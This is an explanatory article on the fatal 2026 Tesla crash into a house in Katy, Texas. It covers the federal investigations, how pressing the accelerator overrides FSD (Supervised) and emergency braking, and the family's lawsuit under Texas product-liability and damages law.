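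NHTSA describes three main parts of a special investigation. Investigators inspect the scene, measuring skid marks and other traces to work out the point of impact and how the vehicle moved. They inspect and photograph the vehicle, its damage and its safety systems. They also interview the people involved and any witnesses. They add police reports and medical records, and another version of NHTSA's page lists information from the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, pedal and other data around a crash.

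Video and marks on the driveway already showed the car's path, so the scene in Katy was probably the least uncertain part of the case. The driver's interview and the pedal data matter much more, particularly if they disagree. A recorder can show how far the accelerator was pressed, but establishing whether the driver meant to press it requires other evidence, and an interview is one of the few sources.

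The investigators keep the data they collect confidential and leave personal details out of the public file. They rely on voluntary cooperation, so the programme is poorly suited to making a company disclose facts it wants to withhold. Defect investigations are better suited to that. NHTSA already had defect investigations into FSD open when the Katy crash happened, and the special investigation was separate from them.

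Opening the investigation does not mean that NHTSA suspected the software, and the investigation's result cannot settle whether FSD (Supervised) is safe in general. In a January 2018 report on the crash of a 2015 Model S, NHTSA warned that each crash is a unique sequence of events, and that nobody can draw general conclusions about the vehicle's safety systems from it.

Special investigations can affect the rules when enough of them accumulate. NHTSA's census of early crashes involving air bags played a pivotal role in the federal air bag standard. The Katy crash could contribute to something similar for driver assistance, but only alongside many other crashes.

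In July 2025, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the programme for inadequate procedures and made three recommendations. These were still open when FreightWaves covered them in *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety*. The audit is a reason to treat the eventual report with ordinary caution, though it covered the whole programme and came about a year before this crash.

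### Counting the earlier investigations

Reuters counted nearly 50 special investigations of Teslas with driver assistance, and the Associated Press, citing NHTSA's records, counted 46. Reuters probably rounded the same number. The Associated Press counted more than a dozen fatal crashes, while Reuters counted about two dozen people killed. These figures are compatible because some crashes killed more than one person.

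The Associated Press also described its count as crashes of Teslas "using" the technology, while Reuters described crashes in which investigators suspected its use. A list that NHTSA released in June 2021 supports the Reuters wording. It had 36 crashes, 30 of them involving Teslas, and it marked three of the Teslas as "Not in Autopilot", Teslarati reported. For a fourth, from February 2019, NHTSA had not determined whether Autopilot was on, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. Someone using that list could therefore have reported 30 Tesla investigations, 27 without the cases NHTSA had ruled out, or 26 without the undetermined one too.

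If the current total is 46, NHTSA opened about 16 Tesla cases in the five years after that list, compared with 30 in the five years before it. The agency may have had less need to send a team to learn the basic facts once the Standing General Order, issued the same year, made companies report serious crashes themselves. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports under the order, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. That is roughly 85 reports for every special investigation, although the two counts cover somewhat different years.

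### The status of the Katy investigation

NHTSA had published no findings on the Katy crash by early December 2026. The last official mention of its investigation was in the NTSB's report of 15 July, which noted only that NHTSA had opened one. Electrek's page, updated on 15 October, discusses the crash but gives no findings from NHTSA.

NHTSA's silence is normal for this programme. By June 2021, the agency had published reports on only two of the 30 Tesla crashes on its list, though some of the 30 had happened about five years earlier. Its report on the Katy crash could easily take longer than the NTSB's final report.

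The findings of the federal investigation may be worth the wait for outsiders, because Tesla's own filings are unlikely to reveal much. Electrek found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports under the Standing General Order, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. But on the day NHTSA opened its investigation into this crash, the head of Tesla's self-driving software wrote publicly that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator.

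## Tesla's account of 22 June and how pressing the accelerator overrides the software

On 22 June, two Tesla executives disputed the "on Autopilot" headlines in posts on X. One of them gave the first published figures from the car's data.

### What Musk and Elluswamy wrote

Musk replied "Yes, this makes no sense" to reports blaming the software, according to NDTV. His reason, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026), was that "FSD drives slowly through neighborhood streets and this was a high speed crash!"

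Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, was more specific. He wrote that the driver had manually overridden self-driving by pressing the accelerator to 100%, that the car reached 73 mph during the crash, and that the driver still had the pedal down afterwards. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted his post. According to 6abc's *Tesla says driver overrode autopilot before crashing into Texas home, killing grandmother*, the post was a reply complaining about media coverage, not a formal company statement.

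Musk was reasoning from how the software normally behaves. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, which is critical of Tesla, gives his argument some support. It puts the fastest profile, Mad Max, at 15 to 30 mph over the limit, which would have meant at most 60 mph on this street. But the normal speed can't rule out a software fault, because a fault is a departure from normal behaviour. Musk's post could also leave readers thinking that FSD (Supervised) was off, whereas Elluswamy's implied that it was on, since a driver can only override a system that is engaged.

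Elluswamy published three measurements without any of the underlying data, such as a log, a graph of speed against pedal position, or video. He also did not say how fast the car was going when the driver first pressed the pedal, how long he held it, who was steering, or whether the car gave any warning. Tesla did not respond to questions about the crash from the Associated Press or ABC's Houston station.

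According to Electrek's account of later court papers, the driver held the accelerator to the floor for about six seconds. If the car sped up steadily from 25 to 73 mph in that time, it covered about 430 feet, and any 2025 Model 3 can accelerate that quickly. The estimate is rough, partly because Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes the same evidence differently. It says the pedal reached 100% "within six seconds", which could mean less time at full power.

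The NTSB confirmed the 100% figure in July and gave the speed as more than 70 mph, findings that support Elluswamy's main claims. Their implications for the software depend on what an override does.

### An accelerator override, step by step

While FSD (Supervised) is engaged, the software controls the car's speed without the driver using the pedals. If the driver presses the accelerator far enough to request a higher speed than the software has chosen, the driver's input overrides the software. In its Australian manual, Tesla describes this as the way to increase speed manually and warns that the driver is responsible for the car's speed whether or not the system is engaged.

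Pressing the accelerator while the software is driving is a normal part of using the system. Tesla suggests "lightly applying the accelerator" when the car fails to resume after a stop sign or traffic light. According to Electrek, many owners do it at stop signs because they find the software's full stops slow. So an override alone doesn't show that a driver was misusing the car, although pressing the pedal to the floor on a 30 mph street is far from the light press Tesla suggests.

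Turning the wheel disengages FSD (Supervised) but pressing the accelerator does not, so the software presumably continues to steer while the driver overrides its speed. Electrek also says that the driver controls the speed while the software turns, keeps its lane and follows the route. The older Autopilot did this in Key Largo, steering while McGee held the car at 62 mph.

The most serious effect of pressing the accelerator is on braking. In the *Autosteer* chapter of the Model 3 manual, Tesla warns that the car "will not brake for detected obstacles" while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The warning appears in a passage about roads where Autosteer cannot detect the speed limit, and Tesla does not repeat it in the chapter on FSD (Supervised). The newer system may respond differently to a light press, but it would be surprising if it braked with the pedal at 100%.

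Tessie, which makes an app for Tesla owners, keeps a public database of the cars' alerts. Its entry *APP_w216_driverOverriding* describes a warning, "Cruise control will not brake", that appears after the driver has pressed the accelerator for at least 10 seconds. The entry covers Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, so the timing under FSD (Supervised) may differ. If it is the same, a driver who floors the pedal for six seconds before crashing would not see the warning. McGee got this kind of alert in Key Largo because his override lasted much longer.

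Tesla says that Autosteer returns to its set speed when the driver releases the accelerator. FSD (Supervised) presumably also slows the car to a speed set by the software. According to Elluswamy, the driver in Katy had not released the pedal even after the impact, so the software never regained control of the speed.

The session ends if the driver disengages the system. Tesla says it also ends automatically in certain cases, including when the driver shifts out of Drive, opens a door or unbuckles the seat belt, or when automatic emergency braking activates. If the system disengages because it has become unavailable, for example because a camera is blocked, the car sounds a chime. Tesla describes no such signal for the start of an override, so a driver who presses the accelerator by accident may have little sign, apart from the acceleration itself, that he has taken over the speed.

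### Engaged, overridden or disengaged

The three states divide the driving differently.

| State of FSD (Supervised) | Who controls speed | Who steers | Does the software brake for obstacles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, no override | Software | Software | Yes |
| Engaged, accelerator override | Driver | Software, unless the driver takes over the wheel | Probably not while the pedal is down |
| Disengaged | Driver | Driver | No, though automatic emergency braking may |

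Much of the coverage of the Katy crash confused the second state with the third. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) said the NTSB had found that the acceleration "disabled" the system. *Tesla Crashed Into House After Driver Pressed Accelerator Pedal*, on CarComplaints, reported that pressing the pedal had "disengaged" it. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) went further and described a human as steering.

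The NTSB wrote that the driver "had engaged" FSD (Supervised) at the time of the crash and had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. The police affidavit, as quoted by TechSpot, is more specific. It describes presses of the pedal "overriding the default FSD speed", which identifies speed as the part of the driving that the driver took over.

How to judge the software depends on whether the driver disengaged it or only overrode its speed. If he disengaged it, he was driving the car himself, and the software's performance in the final seconds hardly matters. If he only overrode its speed, it may still have been steering as the car left the road, which raises the question of whether Tesla should have designed it to warn him sooner or limit the power. Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA either way, because the Standing General Order covers any crash in which the system was engaged during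 the preceding 30 seconds.

Who was steering is still unclear. Fox 26 Houston, citing court records, reports that the software had signalled left and begun turning the wheel left when the driver pressed the accelerator. The wheel then started turning right, and the car headed toward the house. Electrek interprets this as the driver cancelling the turn. If he did so by turning the wheel, he disengaged the system under Tesla's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's statement that it was engaged. But the software may have straightened the wheel itself because the car was going too fast to make the turn. A record of the force on the steering wheel could settle this, but nobody has published one. Condon's headline may be correct, but it goes beyond what the NTSB reported.

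### Why emergency braking may yield to the accelerator

Automatic emergency braking is a separate safety feature that works whether or not FSD (Supervised) is engaged. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, in the Philippine edition of the manual, gives the feature's speed range as about 5 to 200 km/h (3 to 124 mph), so the Katy car was not going too fast for it. But Tesla says the feature does not apply the brakes, or stops applying them, in several situations, including when the driver accelerates hard while the car is braking itself.

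In an older edition, Tesla describes a "hard" press as one that takes the pedal from below 90% to above 90% during the braking. Read literally, neither edition covers a driver who is already pressing the accelerator to the floor before the braking would begin, as the driver in Katy apparently was. But a press strong enough to cancel the braking would presumably also prevent it.

The system may also not have acted because the obstacle was a brick house. The objects Tesla lists for the system are vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Tesla has not disclosed whether the car detected the wall as an obstacle or attempted to brake.

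A car needs roughly 200 feet to stop from 73 mph on dry asphalt. Full braking over the last 100 feet would therefore have removed about half of the Tesla's kinetic energy, and it would still have hit the house, but at about 50 mph.

Letting the driver override the software is standard practice. UN Regulation No. 152, the international rule for automatic emergency braking in cars, lets the driver interrupt the braking with a positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as "kick-down", pressing the accelerator to the floor. The US does not apply UN vehicle rules, but Tesla and other makers design cars for markets that do.

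The main reason for the practice is that these systems make mistakes. Tesla drivers have complained for years of "phantom braking", when the car brakes for a hazard that isn't there. NHTSA received hundreds of complaints about it, according to Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*, and closed its investigation only in July 2026, after reports had fallen to a handful. A driver whose car brakes for nothing on a busy highway needs a quick way to override the braking. A driver may also have to accelerate out of danger, such as when clearing a railway crossing. And if the law holds the driver responsible for everything the car does, there is a good case for letting the driver override it.

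The objection to this rule is that it relies on a floored pedal as a sign that the driver is aware. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will press it hardest when the danger is greatest, which cancels the braking the driver is trying to get. The pedal also overrides the braking if a driver has lost consciousness with a foot on it. In both cases, the driver has not chosen to override the software.

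Both sides have a point, and which matters more probably depends on the road. Drivers have good reasons to use full power when joining a highway, but almost none on a residential street that ends in front of a house. Tesla already treats residential roads differently for Autosteer, which can cruise there at no more than 5 mph above the speed limit, though the driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator. A cap on overrides of, for example, 20 mph over the limit on residential streets would have held the Katy driver to 50 mph. It would also sometimes act on a wrong speed limit, and some drivers would hate it. When the European Union made speed assistance compulsory in new cars, it took the cautious option of letting drivers override the system with the accelerator.

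### Systems that limit a mistaken press

Carmakers have been more willing to overrule the accelerator at parking speeds. Tesla's system, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, reduces the motor's power, and sometimes brakes, when the driver presses the accelerator while an object is in the car's immediate path. It works only when the car is stopped or moving at less than 16 km/h (10 mph). In Tesla's example, a driver parked in front of a closed garage door presses hard on the accelerator, and the car still hits the door, but with less force.

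According to *DI_a187_pedalMisapplication* in Tessie's alert database, the car cuts power when the driver presses the accelerator past a set threshold and the driver assistance system detects an object ahead with high confidence. The screen tells the driver to release the pedal, and pressing it again after releasing it restores power. This is a sensible test because a driver who means to accelerate can easily do this, while one who thinks the pedal is the brake is likely to keep pressing.

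Another safeguard cuts power to the motor when a driver presses both pedals at once, according to Tessie's *DI_a164_brakeOverride*. It could not have helped in Katy, where the driver did not touch the brake in the final minute, according to Electrek's account of the charging document.

Other makers, especially in Japan, sell similar systems. Toyota's and Nissan's reduce power or brake when the driver presses the accelerator hard with a wall or vehicle close ahead. Since 2020, Toyota has also sold an option in Japan that limits sudden acceleration at low speed even when there is no obstacle. It distinguishes abnormal presses of the pedal from deliberate acceleration, such as when pulling out to pass.

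Japan, where crashes by older drivers have made pedal error a public concern, also led the way in regulating it. UN Regulation No. 175, which countries agreed in late 2024, sets a test for "acceleration control for pedal error". The car stands still with an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres away, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h, and at least 30% slower than it would have without the system. Japan will require such systems on new automatic car models from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later.

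None of these would likely have prevented the Katy crash. They are designed for a car that is stationary or creeping toward something nearby, such as a shop window. The Tesla had a few hundred feet of open street ahead, and by the time it was close to the house, it was going several times the maximum speed at which Obstacle-Aware Acceleration works. Toyota's option comes closest because it doesn't require an obstacle, but whether it would have intervened depends on how slowly the car was moving when the driver pressed the pedal.

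Another Tesla feature, Multi-Collision Braking, may apply the brakes after a first impact if the air bags or seat-belt tensioners have fired. The Katy car hit a curb before it hit the house, but hitting a curb does not necessarily set off an air bag. Tesla does not say whether pressing the accelerator cancels this braking too.

In September 2026, Tesla gave its software more power to intervene when it began releasing Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch on FSD (Supervised) by itself. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), the feature can act when a manual driver is inattentive or when the driver may have disengaged FSD (Supervised) unintentionally. Tesla also announced that the feature would act when emergency braking may not be enough to prevent an imminent collision, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual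 driving*. Electrek worries that steering in response to a false alarm is more dangerous than braking.

Even this feature would probably not have helped in Katy. Notebookcheck reports that it requires a divided highway. It also responds to accidental disengagement but not to accidental override, and as far as the NTSB has reported, the system in Katy was still engaged. But the feature means Tesla now sells cars that sometimes do not defer to the driver, which weakens the argument that a car must always do so.

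### How the car senses and records the pedal

A modern accelerator has no mechanical link to the motor. Sensors measure how far the pedal is pressed, and a computer converts the reading into a power request. A reading of "100%" therefore means the pedal was at the end of its travel, but does not show what pressed it or why. Carmakers fit two sensors so that the computer can compare their readings. Tesla has said that its pedals have two independent sensors and that the motor loses power if the system finds an error.

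The car sends the readings to more than one place, including the event data recorder, which is part of the air bag control module and saves its data when a crash triggers it. US rules do not require carmakers to install a recorder, but they specify what one must save. For a 2025 car, that includes speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. The recorder must save these twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. At 73 mph, a car travels more than 50 feet between readings. NHTSA has since adopted a stricter standard of ten readings a second for 20 seconds, but this car did not have to meet it.

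A five-second recording may be too short here. If the driver held the pedal down for six seconds, the first reading could already show the pedal at 100% and miss the moment he pressed it. The rules also don't require a recorder to save whether driver assistance was engaged, so a standard recorder could confirm the pedal position and the speed without showing what the software was doing just before.

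That information comes from Tesla's logs. Ordinary cars store fault codes, while Tesla's computers record "alerts" that also cover normal behaviour and particular situations, such as shifting gear with a foot off the brake, according to iFixit's *Model S Alert Codes*. The cars also store camera footage and data from the driving software, and send some of it to Tesla. Elluswamy was probably able to post figures within three days because Tesla had received data from the car remotely.

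The maker of a car with a recorder must make sure a tool for reading it is commercially available. Under a 2015 federal law, the recorder's data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or the authority of a federal safety investigation to access it. Tesla's internal logs, by contrast, are in its own formats, and outsiders usually depend on the company to supply and interpret them. The *Benavides* plaintiffs needed a hacker to recover data that Tesla had said it did not have.

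Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash* reports that the driver in Katy agreed to the search in writing. KPRC (2026) reported that investigators downloaded data from the air bag module, dash camera and exterior video, and data on steering, braking, acceleration and speed. This goes well beyond what the standard recorder must hold, and it means that Tesla did not have the only copy.

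### What an independent check can establish

If the recorder and Tesla's logs show the same pedal position and speed, it is much less likely that Tesla chose or altered its figures. Investigators can also check the speed without the car's data by timing the Tesla on video between two points a known distance apart. The neighbours who heard it accelerating also support the account, though more weakly.

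But the recorder and the logs get their pedal readings from the same sensors, so the two could agree and both be wrong. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Suggests Accelerator Pedal Defect Maybe Responsible for Texas Woman Death*, a post on a personal blog, suspects this kind of fault. It cites other drivers who say they never touched the accelerator, though Tesla recorded it at a constant 100%, and argues that holding a pedal there takes a lot of effort.

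The theory requires a fault that makes both sensors give matching false readings without recording an error. This is possible but unlikely. NHTSA looked for similar faults when it reviewed more than 200 crashes in response to a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas. It rejected the petition in January 2021, finding no evidence of a fault in the pedals, motors or brakes, and attributed the crashes to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. That review did not include a 2025 Model 3, so investigators still have reason to test the Katy car's pedal if it is intact enough.

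The NTSB's confirmation is better evidence than Elluswamy's post because the agency examined data from the car and has no product to defend. It has not said which device the data came from or who decoded it. Tesla is a party to the investigation, and manufacturers often help the NTSB interpret their data. The agency normally opens a public docket with its factual reports near the end of a case. That may be the first chance for outsiders to see when the driver pressed the pedal and what the software was doing then.

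## The family's lawsuit against Tesla and the driver, from 23 June

Four days after the crash, before the NTSB had opened its files, Martha Avila's daughter Jennifer Barbour and son-in-law Justin Barbour sued Tesla and the driver. The lawsuit gives them the power to force Tesla to hand over its records, which a special crash investigation lacks.

### The claims and the course of the case

Bloomberg News' *Tesla Sued After Woman Was Killed by Car Crashing Into House* (2026) gives the case as *Justin Barbour v. Tesla*, number 202642166. Covering Katy News reports that it was filed in Harris County's 61st District Court on Tuesday 23 June. Electrek's *Tesla sued over fatal crash in Texas home that killed 76-year-old woman* says it was filed on Monday, but McClenagan's *Houston law firm says it plans to sue Tesla* (2026) reported that on Monday afternoon the family's lawyers were still only planning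 to sue.

The Barbours are suing for themselves and for Avila's estate. Their wrongful-death claim seeks compensation for her relatives' loss. Texas limits this compensation to a spouse, children and parents, so the claim belongs to Jennifer Barbour and not to her husband or their children. A separate survival claim covers what Avila could have sued for had she lived. Justin Barbour is also suing over injuries to his neck, back and shoulders. The family accuses the driver of negligence and gross negligence, and Tesla of selling a defectively designed car, failing to warn of its dangers and marketing it deceptively.

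The family is seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages. The figure doesn't indicate how much they hope to win, because plaintiffs must place their claim in a bracket under Texas court rules, and "over $1,000,000" is the highest bracket.

The family also demanded that Tesla preserve the car, its event data recorder, the Autopilot and FSD logs, the data the car sent to Tesla, the software versions, and the camera and sensor recordings. Ryan Zehl, one of their lawyers, said Tesla must already have the accelerator data, since an executive had posted some of it. "We don't have it. We will request it," he said in ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026). He also mentioned the collision snapshot, the file that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* spent years trying to get. If a company deliberately destroys evidence after such a demand,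 a Texas judge can tell jurors to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

Tesla had not responded in court by 25 June. Texas gives defendants about three weeks to answer after they receive the papers, so Tesla has presumably done so since, but by early December no news report had described its answer, a ruling or a trial date. Its answer may resemble the one it gave in another Texas suit, over the door handles of a Model Y. In that case Tesla denied every material allegation, demanded proof and blamed others, including the driver, according to *Tesla Answers Door Handle Lawsuit Involving Model Y*. General denials like this are routine in Texas and give little indication of the defence a company will eventually use.

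The case may never reach a jury. Bloomberg News counted more than a dozen lawsuits that blamed Tesla's technology for fatal crashes. Tesla settled several confidentially and won two California trials in 2023. It has settled several more since the *Benavides* verdict, according to Marquette Law School. A settlement here would compensate the family but could keep the car's data from becoming public.

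### What Texas requires for a design defect

The main claim against Tesla is that its design was defective, and Texas makes this harder to prove than Florida does. Section 82.005 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code requires the plaintiff to show that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a "producing cause" of the harm. The alternative must meet three conditions:

- It would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it.
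- It would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness.
- It was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control.

The courts also require that the design was unreasonably dangerous, which jurors judge by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Ordinary consumers' expectations are one factor in that judgment, though in Florida they can be enough on their own.

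A producing cause is a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, without which the harm would not have happened. A crash can have more than one, so the driver's conduct does not automatically clear Tesla of liability. But the family has to show that a different design would have changed the outcome even with this driver pressing the accelerator to the floor.

Texas law also presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. This presumption is unlikely to help Tesla much, because no such standard specifies how a Level 2 system must monitor its driver or respond to an override.

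The family's lawyers sued the day after Elluswamy posted his figures from the car's data, so they knew what Tesla would argue. The police evidence and the NTSB's report came out only in July. The lawyers therefore chose their three main theories of defect and the failure-to-warn claim before there was any independent account of the car's data.

### Failure to detect the end of the road

The family alleges that the software failed to recognise that the street ended and that a house stood beyond it. They say Tesla's systems have a documented history of missing stationary objects and the ends of roads, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla sued after Katy crash leaves 76-year-old woman dead* (2026). They cite a 2023 Washington Post analysis that linked Autopilot to at least 17 fatal incidents. FSD (Supervised) is a different and newer system, so those incidents are weak evidence of whether it can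 recognise the end of a street.

Marquette Law School suggests that the Key Largo crash is a closer parallel. In that crash, the car detected the edge of "drivable space" but did not react, and Cummings testified that she did not know why. If the Katy car also detected the danger and did not react, the flaw would be in how the software responds to what it detects.

Tesla will probably reply that the software was not controlling the speed. But the NTSB found that the system was engaged, so the family can still ask what it detected. Bloomberg News reported Elluswamy as saying that the system was not engaged, but this confuses an override with disengagement.

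The published evidence doesn't settle this. According to court records described by Fox 26 Houston, the software was starting a left turn when the driver pressed the accelerator, but a car at the end of Rose Hollow Lane can only turn right. If he pressed the pedal about six seconds before the crash, the car was probably still a few hundred feet from the house, and the software may have been about to turn off the street well before its end. In that case, the software had not failed to detect anything when the driver took over the speed. But if it was starting to turn left where there was no road, that would be evidence of the kind of error the family alleges. Tesla's logs should contain the planned route, which would show which explanation is right.

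The family would also need an alternative design that works even when the driver floors the pedal, such as a limit on how far a driver can override the speed on a residential street. By the same rough physics as before, a car held to 50 mph takes a little under 100 feet to stop, so that limit, combined with full automatic braking over the last 100 feet, could have stopped the car at about the front of the house.

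Tesla would reply that such a design makes the car less useful. But it could not easily claim that the design was technically infeasible in 2025, because its cars already cut power for suspected pedal errors at parking speeds. In a lawsuit over another fatal crash, for which Tesla also denies responsibility, the plaintiffs already list the car's pedal-misapplication feature among its defects, according to *Tesla Denies Responsibility For Deaths in Dryerman vs. Tesla*.

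### Driver monitoring and the research on complacency

The family also alleges that Tesla failed to monitor the driver properly. It argues that supervising the software makes drivers complacent, and that Tesla knows this and should have done more to keep the driver attentive.

Research broadly supports the first step. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then drove toward a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag without reacting to it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Some later said they had trusted the car to deal with it. This result is awkward for Tesla because it means a camera can show that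 a driver is watching the road but not that the driver is ready to intervene.

Drivers' habits also change over weeks of use. In a study published in 2021, Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. By the end, those with a Volvo that could steer itself within a lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

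In a 2024 study of Tesla's attention warnings by IIHS and MIT, fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with the system on. The car gave them 3,858 warnings. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things between warnings, so they had learned to satisfy the system rather than to stay attentive. The group was small, and the older system checked for hands on the wheel, so the cabin camera in a 2025 car may work better.

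However, Lohani and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference in alertness or mental workload between manual and automated driving. They measured heart rate and reaction times in 71 people who drove four partly automated cars, including a Tesla, on interstate highways. But these were experimental drives, and complacency probably builds up over weeks of uneventful trips. Supervised automation seems to make many drivers less ready to act, though the size of the effect depends on the system and how long they have used it.

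The evidence that complacency leads to a floored accelerator is much weaker. Electrek suggests that a driver who has stopped paying close attention is startled when the car does something unexpected near a turn, and hits the accelerator instead of the brake. This fits the reported left turn and would explain the floored pedal without assuming that the driver meant to go 73 mph through a neighbourhood. But it is a guess about what he was thinking, and none of these studies examined whether automation makes drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal.

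Nobody has published evidence of where the driver was looking or whether the car had warned him that evening. If the logs show repeated warnings, the family could argue that Tesla should have locked him out earlier, as the *Benavides* plaintiffs did about the Key Largo driver, who had 23 "strikeouts". This theory fails on causation if the logs show that he was attentive and pressed the pedal deliberately, because better monitoring would have made no difference.

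### Warnings and marketing

In Texas, a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knows or should know about, but need not warn of obvious ones. Tesla will probably say that everyone knows the danger of flooring the accelerator on a residential street, and that its manual makes the driver responsible for speed at all times. In its brief for Tesla in the *Benavides* appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the same argument about distracted driving.

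Texas precedent helps Tesla here. In *General Motors v. Saenz* (1993), a case about an overloaded truck, the state's supreme court refused to presume that people who had ignored a warning would have followed a better one. The family will need evidence that a different warning would have changed what this driver did.

The family may have more success with a narrower complaint. The manual's chapter on FSD (Supervised) lacks the Autosteer chapter's warning about braking during an override. A driver could reasonably know that he must supervise the car and still believe that it would stop before hitting a house. The Key Largo driver believed something similar about parked vehicles, but whether the Katy driver did is unknown. He seems to have known the system fairly well. Investigators found searches on his phone from May, including "Tesla FSD too conservative", according to News18a. That suggests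 he wanted the car to drive faster, so he might not have heeded another warning. If he pressed the accelerator by mistake, a warning about overrides could not have helped him, because he did not know he was overriding anything.

In the marketing claim, the family argues that Tesla exaggerated what its systems could do and played down the need for supervision. California's ruling against the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" gives that argument some support, although it applied California law. Tesla could reply as it did after another crash that killed someone outside the Tesla. According to a document published by the Oregon Legislature, Tesla argued that even if it had made misleading statements, it had not made them to the relatives who sued. The judge still let that case go to trial.

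The objection may be stronger in Texas if the Barbours rely on the state's deceptive trade practices statute, which allows only consumers to sue. They never bought the car. They could still use Tesla's advertising as evidence of why the driver trusted the software, but they would have to show what he had seen and believed.

### Sudden unintended acceleration

As an alternative, the family suggests that the car accelerated by itself. They call this "sudden unintended acceleration" and say that Tesla knew of the problem and failed to fix it, according to Covering Katy News. This theory contradicts much of the case against the driver, who would be much less to blame if the car sped up by itself, but Texas allows plaintiffs to plead contradictory theories.

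Chris Adkins, another of the family's lawyers, called Tesla's account "a little bit fishy" in ABC7 Chicago's *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026). He reasoned that a driver who kept his foot on the accelerator throughout the crash should have a shattered leg. The NTSB later described the driver's injuries as minor, so his leg was apparently intact, as Adkins said. But an intact leg is weak evidence of where his foot was, because seat belts, air bags and the crushing of the car's front end protect drivers' legs in many severe crashes. Even if the pedal reading after the impact were wrong, the car's speed depended on what happened before the impact, and the NTSB reported that the pedal reached 100% before the crash.

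Texas law is also unusually demanding on this point. In *Nissan Motor Co. v. Armstrong* (2004), a driver said her Nissan had accelerated by itself into a building. The Texas Supreme Court held that unintended acceleration alone does not prove a defect. A plaintiff needs expert testimony and objective evidence that a specific defect caused it. The court also limited the use of reports about other accidents to those that happened in reasonably similar conditions. So the Barbours cannot prove a defect just by listing Tesla owners who say their cars accelerated unexpectedly.

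The family's lawyers would need to identify a matching fault in both pedal sensors, or a single fault that sent power to the motor and also recorded a pedal press that never happened. Neither the sheriff's office nor the NTSB has reported any such fault, and this is currently the family's weakest theory. The lawyers still had good reason to include it in June, before anyone outside Tesla had reported the pedal data, because it gives them grounds to demand the pedal, the motor controller and their records.

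### Dividing fault and damages in Texas

If the case reaches a verdict against both defendants, the jury assigns each a percentage of responsibility under chapter 33 of the same Texas code. A plaintiff who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing, but that rule hardly matters here because the car hit people inside their own house.

In Texas, the plaintiffs can collect all of the damages from a defendant who is more than 50% responsible. Any other defendant pays only its own share. Florida has largely abolished this kind of joint liability, so each defendant there normally pays only its own share, even if it is more than 50% responsible.

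A Texas jury might, for example, value the losses at $10 million, with $1 million for economic losses (such as medical bills, property damage and the childcare Avila provided) and $9 million for grief and other non-economic harm. If it assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, as the Florida jury did, Tesla would owe $3.3 million. The driver would be liable for up to the full $10 million because his share is over 50%, though the family couldn't collect more than $10 million in total. If he could pay only $100,000, they would receive $3.4 million. If the percentages were reversed, Tesla would be liable for the full $10 million and would bear the loss if the driver couldn't pay his share.

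Chapter 41 of the code requires clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or gross negligence for punitive damages. Gross negligence means the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk and went ahead with conscious indifference to others. The jury must also be unanimous on punitive damages, whereas ten of twelve jurors can decide the rest of the case.

Texas then caps the punitive damages against each defendant, with exceptions for certain serious crimes. The cap is either $200,000 or the sum of twice the economic damages and up to $750,000 of the non-economic damages, whichever is greater. In this example the cap is $2.75 million if the court counts the full losses rather than only Tesla's share. The table compares this with Florida's cap of three times the compensatory damages, calculated first on Tesla's share alone and then on the full losses.

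| $10 million in losses, 67% driver, 33% Tesla | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's compensatory damages | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Driver's liability for compensatory damages | Up to $10 million | $6.7 million |
| Highest punitive damages against Tesla | $2.75 million | $9.9 million or $30 million |
| Highest total against Tesla | $6.05 million | $13.2 million or $33.3 million |

Tesla could therefore owe a fraction of the Florida award even if a Texas jury divided fault in exactly the same way. For a Texas court to allow the $200 million in punitive damages that the Florida jury imposed, jurors would have to find nearly $100 million in economic losses. The death of a retired 76-year-old grandmother would not produce economic losses that large.

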